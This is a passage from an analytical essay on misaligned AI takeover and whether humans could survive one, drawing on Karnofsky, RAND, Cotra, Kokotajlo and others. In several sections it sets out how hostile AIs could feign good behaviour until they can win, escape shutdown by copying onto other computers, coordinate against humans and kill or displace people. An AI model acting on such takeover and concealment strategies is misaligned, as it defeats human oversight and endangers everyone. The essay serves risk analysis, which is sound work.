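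These experiments are good evidence that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, which Critch's story and *Gradual Disempowerment* both require. They are weak evidence about a race between superintelligences. None of the agents could gain lasting power by moving first, and a few sentences of instruction sometimes removed the problem. The gap between teams and single agents also didn't rise or fall consistently with the models' abilities, so there is no trend to extrapolate to superintelligence. But many of the remedies needed someone to appoint a leader or change the instructions. Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups that agents form on their own may have no leader, and after a takeover no human could appoint one.

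### Whether AIs could agree to wait

Capable AIs might be much better than people at making and enforcing agreements. Suppose A and B agree to pause, and each inspects the other's factories every day. If B secretly resumes building, A finds out a day later and resumes too. B's one-day lead raises its share from 50% to 50.6%, but B loses the 1 point it would have had for human survival. It ends up with 50.6 points instead of 51, so it does better to keep the agreement. The agreement would fail if B could hide its factories for much longer than a day.

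The AIs could also replace themselves with a single successor that served them both. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) finds that a shared AI is more attractive to its owners if it accounts for their different beliefs. Suppose A and B are each 70% sure of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Each expects to get 56% by fighting, so neither will accept an equal split. But a successor could promise 90% to whichever side turned out to be stronger in a harmless test, and 10% to the other. Each side would then expect 66%, so both would prefer the deal to war.

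However, peace between AIs wouldn't be enough to save people. Raemon mentions the European powers that divided up Africa with little regard for Africans, and AIs that didn't care about people could divide up the Earth in the same way. If the AIs cared slightly about people, an agreement would let them act on that concern, because each would lose almost nothing by pausing if the others paused too. Without an agreement, people's best hope might be that one of the rival AIs needed their help.

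## Resisting an AI with equal or better technology

A rival AI would want people's help only while they had something to offer, such as factories, soldiers or labor, and how long that lasted would depend on the AI's technology. An AI at *parity* has only the technology that people have, including the same chips, drones and robots, while one with *superiority* has inventions that people lack and may not understand. People who disagree about whether humanity could win a fight against an AI often assume different levels of AI technology.

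Most arguments about resistance concern preventing a takeover. After a takeover, people would have to win back the power they had lost.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if their technology were only equal to people's. He imagines AIs that can each do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and that for some reason work together against humanity. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack the Earth using only the internet.

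His estimate of their number uses figures adapted from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the first such AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies also wouldn't sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion employees. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more computers and soon number in the billions. But an AI that took a hundred times less computing to train would start with only 3 million copies.

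With better data than was available in 2022, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. On software tasks, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Combining this with a second method based on the speed of human thought, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that AI could already do.

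The world's total is larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 500 million tokens per second when running a large open model on long tasks. If that model needs as many tokens as GPT-5, this is enough for 5 to 54 million workers. Capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the number to 300 million between 2027 and 2029. It could reach that level sooner if models become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

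AIs have also become more like the ones Karnofsky imagined. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that AIs complete about half the time. The time a person needs for these tasks rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours by early 2026.

### Speed, unity, secrecy and possessions

AIs can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. Each copy would do a year's thinking in a week. But ships would take just as long to cross the Pacific, and concrete just as long to set. If a research project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, thinking 50 times faster makes the whole project only 4.6 times faster.

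People often object that many companies and governments will have AIs, so no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs have goals opposed to humanity's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their combined strength against that of people. This reply assumes the AIs would coordinate, but present AI agents often work together badly even when they share a goal, as the experiments with teams showed. Copies of one model might do better than AIs from rival companies, which may have nothing in common except that they aren't human.

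People could also switch off the computers of any AI they knew to be hostile. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they can win, as people planning a revolution usually do. He thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. He also expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere to run that people couldn't shut down, perhaps with the help of human allies. Allowing only a few AIs to run might not prevent this. Carl Shulman calls the world's other computers "dry tinder everywhere" because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto them.

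At parity, people's greatest advantage is that they start out with nearly everything, including the weapons, mines and power plants. Intelligence can't always make up for a bad starting position. The chess engine Stockfish would lose to a decent club player if it began with only its king and pawns. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, points out that an AI without a body could still control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. But there is still little of this equipment relative to the number of people. According to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, about one for every thousand people of working age. Karnofsky, however, expects people to give up this advantage themselves by putting AIs in charge of companies, vehicles and weapons, because they benefit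 from doing so.

### What AIs need from people

A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Its computers need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could try to learn the work, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than they would notice its bad goals.

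One reader objected that the post misses some obvious partial solutions because it doesn't try to solve these problems as an AI would. One is to wait. Companies already want to automate mines, power plants and chip factories, so an AI could practice in the open, with its owners' encouragement. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to delay killing everyone, but not to spare them for good. It also doesn't rule out a takeover. Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but thinks they could plausibly rule the world while people still did some of the physical work.

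Experts' estimates of when AIs could manage without humans differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says AIs will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He doubts that robots will soon have hands as sensitive as ours or work for years without breaking down. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, and they still haven't. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

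Cotra thinks poor brains limit robots more than poor bodies do, and that the brains are improving quickly. She expects companies to train AIs on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because demand for chips is so high. She also mentions a route that needs no humanoid robots, in which AIs design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Humanoid robots are still rare, but their numbers are rising. More than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Lee talks about needing 100 million to a billion robots. If 2026 production is 44,000 and doubles every year, the total will reach 100 million in about ten years. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments quadrupled this year, and at that rate it would take five to six years. Sellers adds that most of the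 machines are still in labs and showrooms, so the count is a poor measure of how much work they could do.

An AI could also need fewer people before it could do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that AIs now depend on tens of millions of people. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes superintelligences that steer today's robots directly or coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone. Lee finds it plausible that an AI could one day run a society this way, but he thinks it would still need tens of millions of workers because the jobs are scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site.

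If Lee is right, an AI that took over at parity would have a strong reason to keep those workers alive, and they could threaten to strike. But 50 million people are less than 1% of humanity, so the AI's need for labor wouldn't protect most of us, and that need would be temporary. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes two stages of automation. In the first, machines can barely keep an industry going without people, and in the second, removing people would *raise* its output, as it already does in chess. Once AIs reached the second stage in everything needed to make and run them, she writes, every country would depend on an automated military and AIs could trivially take over.

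### Why a lead in technology can be decisive

A simple model of battle, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, shows how a technological lead can produce a lopsided result. Suppose that one side has x fighters who each disable a enemies per hour, and the other has y fighters who each disable b. Then

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

The first side wins if ax² is greater than by², where x and y are the sizes of the two forces and a and b are the effectiveness of their weapons. Because force size is squared, an army that faces ten times as many enemies needs weapons 100 times as effective to break even. If both sides' weapons are equally effective, the side that can field more people or machines has the advantage. But if the forces are equal in size and one side's weapons are 100 times as effective, that side destroys the other while losing only 0.5%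 of its own force. A side takes no losses if the enemy can't find or reach it.

Real battles have come close to this. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery faced about twice as many men. It killed some 12,000 of them and lost about 50.

The losing side may also never learn why it lost. During the Second World War, Britain found and sank German submarines partly because it was reading the German navy's coded messages. German investigators looked into the losses several times and concluded each time that the code was safe, even though they knew about codebreaking and had technology about as good as Britain's. People facing an AI that used unknown science would find it much harder to work out what was happening to them. This is also why nobody can give a reliable account of how a superintelligence would win. Similarly, a beginner playing Stockfish can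 be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

*We'd Lose*, an online supplement to a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists two common objections to the claim that people would lose to a superintelligent AI. The first is that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. That is true, but a technology can overwhelm people without breaking those laws, as machine guns did. The second objection, that an AI would need a long time to develop a decisive lead, is stronger. Even if research went 4.6 times faster than it does now, ten years of progress would take more than two years, and the AI would need laboratories the whole time. People might have a chance if they noticed and could still shut the laboratories.

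The weaker side can sometimes buy weapons it lacks. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, helped by modern rifles it had bought from Europeans. But people facing a superintelligence could get equivalent weapons only from another AI.

### Conquerors and animals

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small groups with a modest advantage have beaten far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. All three knew little about the places they attacked, and they also fought other Europeans. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they had both better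 weapons and more experience with this kind of strategy and diplomacy.

Critics answered that smallpox was a major reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, though he took only ports, not an empire. The conquerors also had some spectacular failures, though Kokotajlo says there weren't many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four of them survived.

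The comparison best fits an AI whose technology only equals ours, because such an AI would need allies. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers in charge.

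The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are a much weaker precedent for extinction than for takeover. The conquerors wanted labor and tribute, so they needed their new subjects alive, and millions of Aztec and Inca descendants are alive today. An AI with enough robots wouldn't need human labor, so it wouldn't have this reason to keep people alive.

Humanity's treatment of other animals is closer to the case of an AI with better technology. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas survive, and a gorilla can't understand why its forest is disappearing. But people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and mosquitoes and have failed, because these animals breed so quickly. The species that people wiped out were often large and slow to breed, like the moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand that disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers'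 arrival. Humans are also large and slow to breed, though they live in far more places than the moa did. One important difference from the animals' situation is that people design the AI, and can study and change it for as long as it remains under their control.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might still be around in a few thousand years, and find serious problems with each.

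The first is a *technical plateau*, in which extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build. They reply that AIs may speed up the research that improves them, and that millions of human-level AIs in control of factories and weapons could be dangerous enough without superintelligence.

The second is a *cultural plateau*, in which humanity bans such research. A ban would be difficult because governments don't agree about the danger, AI is very profitable, and a country that stops still faces the risks its rivals create. Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident could bring about a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody bans them. If accidents do lead to bans, a safety measure that saves a city from a dangerous AI might also prevent the ban that would have saved everyone from the next one.

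The third is *alignment*, in which the AIs' goals give them no reason to destroy us. The AIs needn't be kind; Cappelen and colleagues call the minimum requirement "AI indifference". They doubt it would last, because AIs would compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control. Like Yudkowsky, they also expect developers to replace any AI that simply left people alone. Even lasting indifference wouldn't prevent AIs from killing people as a side effect.

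The last is *oversight*, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Every safeguard has weak points, such as a tired supervisor or a shutdown switch that fails, and even a 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. AIs could help improve the safeguards, but the dangers would sometimes grow faster than the protection. Developers who felt safe would also be tempted to build more powerful AIs.

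Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. "Destruction" here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy.

Once a misaligned superintelligence has taken over, plateaus and oversight have failed. Someone who initially gave each story a 50% chance should now put the chance of destruction at 50% or more, because part of the 50% for alignment covers AIs that would never have tried to take over. The remaining possibilities are the odder ones Cappelen and colleagues mention. AIs might leave people a kind of wildlife refuge, where some people might come to worship the AIs. People might flee the Earth, or several AIs might be too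 busy fighting each other to destroy humanity.

### Deals, avoidance and friendly AIs

A misaligned AI might also find it easier to cooperate with people, or keep out of their way, than to fight them. Those who expect this argue that powerful animals rarely try to exterminate weaker ones. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents. Divers swim around jellyfish rather than kill them. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy an opponent, but also to avoid or work with one, so we can't predict what an AI would do from its ability alone.

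If people and an AI have equal technology, a deal makes sense for both sides. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner. By fighting, the AI can expect 48% of the original total and people can expect 32%, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave people between 32% and 52%. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth of everything, that range falls to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Even that share would be far more than people need to survive, but the range shrinks to nothing as the AI's victory becomes certain and the destruction falls to zero. People would also have to trust the AI to keep the deal after it had grown stronger.

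Avoidance gives even less protection against side effects, because an AI that kept away from people would still be heating the same atmosphere.

People would have a much better chance if other AIs fought on their side. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned AI. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five AIs are misaligned is about 1 in 3,000. But the companies use similar training methods and data, so a flaw in one AI may well be present in all of them. If either all five are misaligned or none are, that chance rises to 20%.

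Friendly AIs would have a large advantage because people would willingly give them chips, power and factories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced models, so there is plenty of spare capacity. But unlike a hostile AI, friendly AIs would have to keep people alive and the planet livable while they fought. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that even AIs that don't care about people might side with them, or at least leave them in peace, if people gave AIs rights and treated them as partners. Any allies strong enough to defeat a superintelligence would also be strong enough to take over.

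## Surviving on Earth in remote places and shelters

People who couldn't defeat a superintelligence might still outlast it in places it had no reason to visit. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and some live in the Arctic, in the Sahara, high in the Andes or on islands that ships reach only a few times a year. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000. Humanity could probably recover from a few thousand, and the survivors would be doing everything they could to stay alive.

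### The RAND study

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and counted only the end of the species as success.

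They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Engineered disease was harder to dismiss. Communities would cut themselves off once they knew what was happening, so an AI would need another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as saying it couldn't tell whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility."

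Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thinks people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unsure how an AI would help bring it about.

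According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that it could get help and avoid detection

Current AI falls well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of it.

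After a takeover, though, an AI would already control the physical systems and have little reason to hide. It would still need to run without human maintainers, which might take years or decades to achieve. The remaining requirement is the aim of causing extinction, and here the study contradicts the argument that extinction could be a side effect. The RAND team considers extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody is trying to cause it. For heating, their reason is that anyone making so much gas would have to conceal it from the rest of the world. This is a good reason while people are in charge, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has already taken control. The three scenarios also leave out waste heat and the loss of sunlight, which could kill people without anyone intending it. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly survey, does include the possibility that technology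 could accidentally make the environment uninhabitable.

Critics of the study also object that it tests only single blows. An AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had won could then keep attacking for as long as it liked. If each blow killed 99% of the people who were left, five blows would leave about one person. Later blows would probably be less effective, because the survivors would be the hardest people to reach. But even if each blow killed only half of those left, 33 blows would leave about one person.

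The RAND team accepts part of this objection. They write that an adversary might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures could make a takeover less deadly, but they wouldn't restrain an AI that had its own factories.

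### What the forecasters thought about survivors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament's definition of extinction was fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of today's population to count.

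Many forecasters thought it almost impossible for AI to reduce humanity below the extinction threshold of 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone have around 10,000 members. Another argued that an AI at war with governments would have no more reason to hunt down people living traditionally in Papua New Guinea, who posed no threat to it, than humans have to exterminate raccoons.

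The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the organizers later asked superforecasters to assume that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%.

The forecasters thought AI was unusually dangerous to survivors. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and AI about a 2% chance. But they considered AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors. The forecasters' arguments about remote villages don't address the possibility that an AI would make the villages unlivable without looking for anyone.

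There are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The forecasters also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. However, the people who did best on the short-term questions weren't consistently more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The mistakes are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are little evidence of how many people would survive it.

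### Disasters that end and changes that last

Remoteness helps most when a danger has to travel to reach people and eventually ends. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died in the influenza pandemic. In nearby Western Samoa, officials let an infected ship land, and the disease killed more than a fifth of the population.

Heat doesn't need a ship. Suppose machines have warmed the whole planet by 30 degrees, and a mountain village is 20 degrees cooler than the coast. The village will be as hot as the coast is now once the planet has warmed by 50 degrees. If warming is proportional to energy use and energy use doubles every year, this takes

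log₂(50 ÷ 30) = 0.74 years

or about nine months. The villagers would gain less than a year by living in one of the coolest places on Earth.

Soot from a nuclear war might dim the sun for about 10 years, so a community with 12 years of food could wait for it to clear. If an AI built and maintained a sunshade, the same community would starve when its food ran out, however remote it was.

If machines spread over the land, people living in the last places they reached would gain very little time. In the fastest-growing solar industry that Binder describes, the covered area doubles every ten days to a month, so an AI that had covered half the land would need at most another month to cover the rest.

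*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies to the forecasters mainly by arguing that an AI's industry has no blast radius and that nobody can become immune to it. This is right about an AI that keeps expanding, but remote people might well survive if an AI stopped early or moved its industry into space, because the damage to the Earth would then stop growing.

### What refuges are for

A *refuge* is a place that people prepare so that a group can outlast a global catastrophe and help civilization recover. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) treats a refuge as useful only if the catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help humanity recover in a way that nobody outside could.

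Most catastrophes fail at least one of these conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave so many people alive that a refuge isn't needed. A hostile force, such as alien invaders or a runaway AI, could probably destroy a refuge as easily as anything else. Climate change and nearby exploding stars could damage the environment for so long that the people inside a refuge would have no livable place to return to.

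Beckstead finds refuges more promising in cases where the sky darkens for a few years or society collapses. Even then, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills. Its advantage would be having a trained group and its supplies in one place, away from the fighting, but a small armed group that seized a grain elevator might do just as well.

Many people already live in something like a refuge. Figures that he collected in 2014 include:

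- more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who know how to live without modern technology
- Swiss bunkers with room for the country's whole population of 7.6 million and a million more, stocked with food for four and a half months
- private shelters from one American company for about 10,000 people, designed to last between six months and five years
- 59 American nuclear submarines, each with a crew of more than 100 who can stay underwater for over 90 days

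If all those submarines had been at sea when everyone else died, humanity would not have counted as extinct under the tournament's rule until the crews ran out of food. But nearly all the crew were men. A few women had served as officers on the larger missile submarines since 2011, and the US Navy didn't expect women on its attack submarines until 2015.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a refuge for as few as 100 people could greatly improve humanity's chances in some disasters. A hundred people couldn't run an industrial society, so he suggests filling the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Beckstead replies that such people would probably survive elsewhere anyway. He concludes that preventing pandemics and nuclear wars, or learning to produce food quickly after a disaster, would probably do more good.

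His objection about AI applies mainly to a hostile AI. An indifferent one wouldn't attack a refuge, although it might build over one. His objection about lasting damage applies to refuges that people intend to leave. A group that could feed itself indefinitely without sunlight wouldn't have to come out.

### Feeding and warming 1,000 people without sunlight

At 100 watts each, 1,000 people need 100 kilowatts of food, which would take about 10 megawatts of sunlight to grow. Plants can use only about half the energy in sunlight, whereas growing lamps can give off nothing but useful light. On the other hand, the lamps turn only about half their electricity into light. The two factors cancel, so the refuge needs

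(100 kilowatts ÷ 0.01) × ½ ÷ ½ = 10 megawatts

of electricity.

Warmth takes much less. Suppose the farm and the living quarters fill a building 100 meters square and 20 meters high, wrapped in half a meter of foam. Heat escapes at the rate

Q = kA(T_in − T_out) ÷ d

where k is how well the foam conducts heat (0.03 watts per meter per degree), A is the building's surface area (28,000 square meters) and d is the thickness of the foam. With the inside at 290 kelvins and the outside at 80, about the temperature of the surface after a thousand years without sunlight, Q is around 350 kilowatts. The lamps would give off almost 30 times as much. The people inside would have to get rid of heat even on a frozen planet.

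Ten megawatts is about one two-millionth of what humanity uses now, and several existing power sources could supply it:

- **Nuclear fission.** Each of the two reactors on Russia's floating power station, the Akademik Lomonosov, can produce 35 megawatts of electricity. At 10 megawatts, a reactor would use up about 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year.
- **Heat from underground.** Iceland's Hellisheiði plant produces about 300 megawatts of electricity from hot rock and water. A refuge would need a site with similar rock, but only a thirtieth of the power.
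- **Diesel.** Generators would burn about 22 million liters a year, enough to fill nine Olympic swimming pools. They would also need air.

If the disaster eventually ends, storing food is far easier than growing it. A thousand people eat about 210 tonnes of dry food a year, so a 50,000-tonne grain ship could carry enough to feed them for more than two centuries. Grain doesn't normally keep that long, but it might on a frozen planet. Without a farm, the people could live in a building 40 meters square and 10 meters high. With the same insulation, it would lose about 60 kilowatts of heat, less than the 100 kilowatts their bodies would give off.

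Keeping the equipment working would be the hardest part. Ten megawatts would run about 17,000 lamps of 600 watts each. If a lamp lasts 50,000 hours, the refuge would use almost 300,000 in a century. A thousand people couldn't staff the factories that make lamps, pumps and reactor parts, so they would have to bring a century's supply or learn to make simpler versions.

Nobody has shown that a sealed refuge would work for even a few years. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay inside Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona with its own farm. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after 16 months the managers had to pump more in. An underground refuge would also lack the sunlight those plants had. One proposal is to build refuges as underground towns that people use every day, so that they find the faults before a disaster, but a working town would also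 have more parts that could fail.

### How easily an AI could find it

All the energy used in a refuge has to leave as heat. With a reactor or diesel generators, the total heat would be closer to 30 megawatts than 10, because they turn only about a third of the heat they produce into electricity.

A refuge giving off 30 megawatts of heat would be easy to overlook on the present Earth. The ground radiates about 390 watts per square meter, so 8 hectares of it give off the same amount. On a planet at 80 kelvins, the ground radiates only 2.3 watts per square meter, and the refuge would give off as much heat as 13 square kilometers of ground.

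The people inside could hide the heat by spreading it out. They would need 5 or 6 square kilometers today, and about 260 on the frozen planet, to keep the ground above them from warming by more than one degree. A refuge that lived on stored food and body heat would be easier to hide, since it would need less than one square kilometer even on the frozen planet, but its food would eventually run out.

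They could also let the rock absorb the heat. In one year, 10 megawatts would warm a cube of rock about 240 meters on each side by 10 degrees. This would hide the refuge for some years, until the rock became too warm to cool it.

Even an AI that was indifferent to people and not searching for them might find a shelter while surveying for minerals, because the shelter's reactor would warm the ground above it. The AI would have no reason to leave a useful reactor alone.

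### The refuge in each case

How long a refuge lasts depends on what the AI does to the planet. The table assumes a refuge with its own power, food and air, and an AI that isn't looking for it.

| What happens | People outside in remote places | People in the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| A war or pandemic during the takeover | Many may survive | Could survive and come out afterward |
| Machines spread over the land | Survive until the machines arrive | Survive until the AI wants the site or what lies beneath it |
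| The average surface temperature reaches 45 °C | Survive only briefly, in the coolest places | Survive while the cooling works |
| A Dyson swarm leaves the Earth dark, at about 5 °C | Starve | Could survive while the equipment lasts |
| The air freezes in the dark | Freeze or starve much earlier | Could survive while the equipment lasts |
| The AI removes the oxygen | Suffocate | Could survive by recycling their air |
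| The AI takes the planet apart | Die | Die |

The dark Earth at 5 °C is the easiest of the lasting changes to survive. People could still breathe the air and go outside for repairs, so they would mainly need light for crops. If they had prepared enough power stations and lamps, far more than 1,000 people could survive.

Heat is harder to survive than cold because a refuge's lamps and people also produce heat. If the air outside were 60 °C, removing 10 megawatts of heat from a refuge at 25 °C would take at least 1.2 megawatts of extra power, and perhaps 4 with real refrigerators. A reactor could supply that, but as the surface got hotter, the refrigerators would need more power and the reactor would get less electricity from its fuel. Digging deeper would help for a while, since heat from the surface takes roughly 300 years to penetrate 100 meters of rock, but the refuge's own heat would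 then be trapped.

A refuge therefore offers more protection from lasting damage than Beckstead's categories suggest, but only if people build it in advance and can maintain it indefinitely. It can't protect them once the AI starts using the ground they are in, so their survival would depend on the AI stopping, leaving or changing its goals before then.

### Advice on surviving an AI catastrophe

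Most practical advice concerns disasters much smaller than human extinction. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then going back to preventing the disasters. It says this could help in AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* recommends learning to live without electricity or supply chains, partly because an AI could take control by destroying or seizing institutions and infrastructure without killing most people. Preparing would also show others that the danger was worth taking seriously. This advice is sensible for surviving a failed takeover or the early months of a successful one, but people growing their own food would still need sunlight.

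More ambitious proposals appear mostly in online discussions. One is to live in a hut deep in the forest, with stone tools and no electricity, on land with nothing worth mining. An AI that was removing threats with as little effort as possible might ignore a few people who used no detectable technology. They would be harder to find than people in a bunker, but more exposed to heat, cold and hunger. Hiding can work without any goodwill from the AI, provided that its expansion stops before it makes the forest uninhabitable.

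Another suggestion is to buy a good boat, since an AI would probably use up the land before the sea. The sea covers about 71% of the planet, so if the area covered by machines doubled every month, machines that had already covered all the land would cover the sea too in less than two months. People on boats would also depend on fish, which depend on sunlight.

Others hope to be too harmless to be worth killing, as ants usually are to people. Harmlessness protects people from an AI that kills only to remove threats, but not from one that wants their land, unless it also cares slightly about them. Similarly, people who usually ignore ants still kill them when they lay a foundation. Whether an AI that wants the land would remove the people on it depends on whether that would take more resources than the AI would gain. Suppose a village occupies one square kilometer, where Binder's panels would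 produce about 40 megawatts on average. If the AI sent a thousand robots, each using one kilowatt, to spend a whole day clearing the site, the panels would need only 36 minutes to replace the energy the robots used.

Some people would rather be preserved and revived later. Cryonics companies already store bodies in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvins in the hope that future doctors can repair them. The nitrogen slowly boils away, so someone has to keep refilling it. If Earth lost its sunlight, its surface would eventually approach the same temperature, and the bodies would stay cold with much less refilling. To be revived, the stored people would need surviving humans with enough technology, an AI, or some later visitor to choose to bring them back, and they would need the AI to leave their bodies alone until then. Nobody knows whether revival is possible.

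In *Message to Any Future AI*, the futurist Alexey Turchin (2021) appeals directly to any future AI, above all an unfriendly one, arguing that it has several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. The message could work only if the AI found those reasons convincing, and a superintelligence would probably have thought of them already. In an earlier roadmap for preventing global catastrophes, Turchin (2014) wrote that his fallback plans gave only a small chance of survival.

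## Escaping into space

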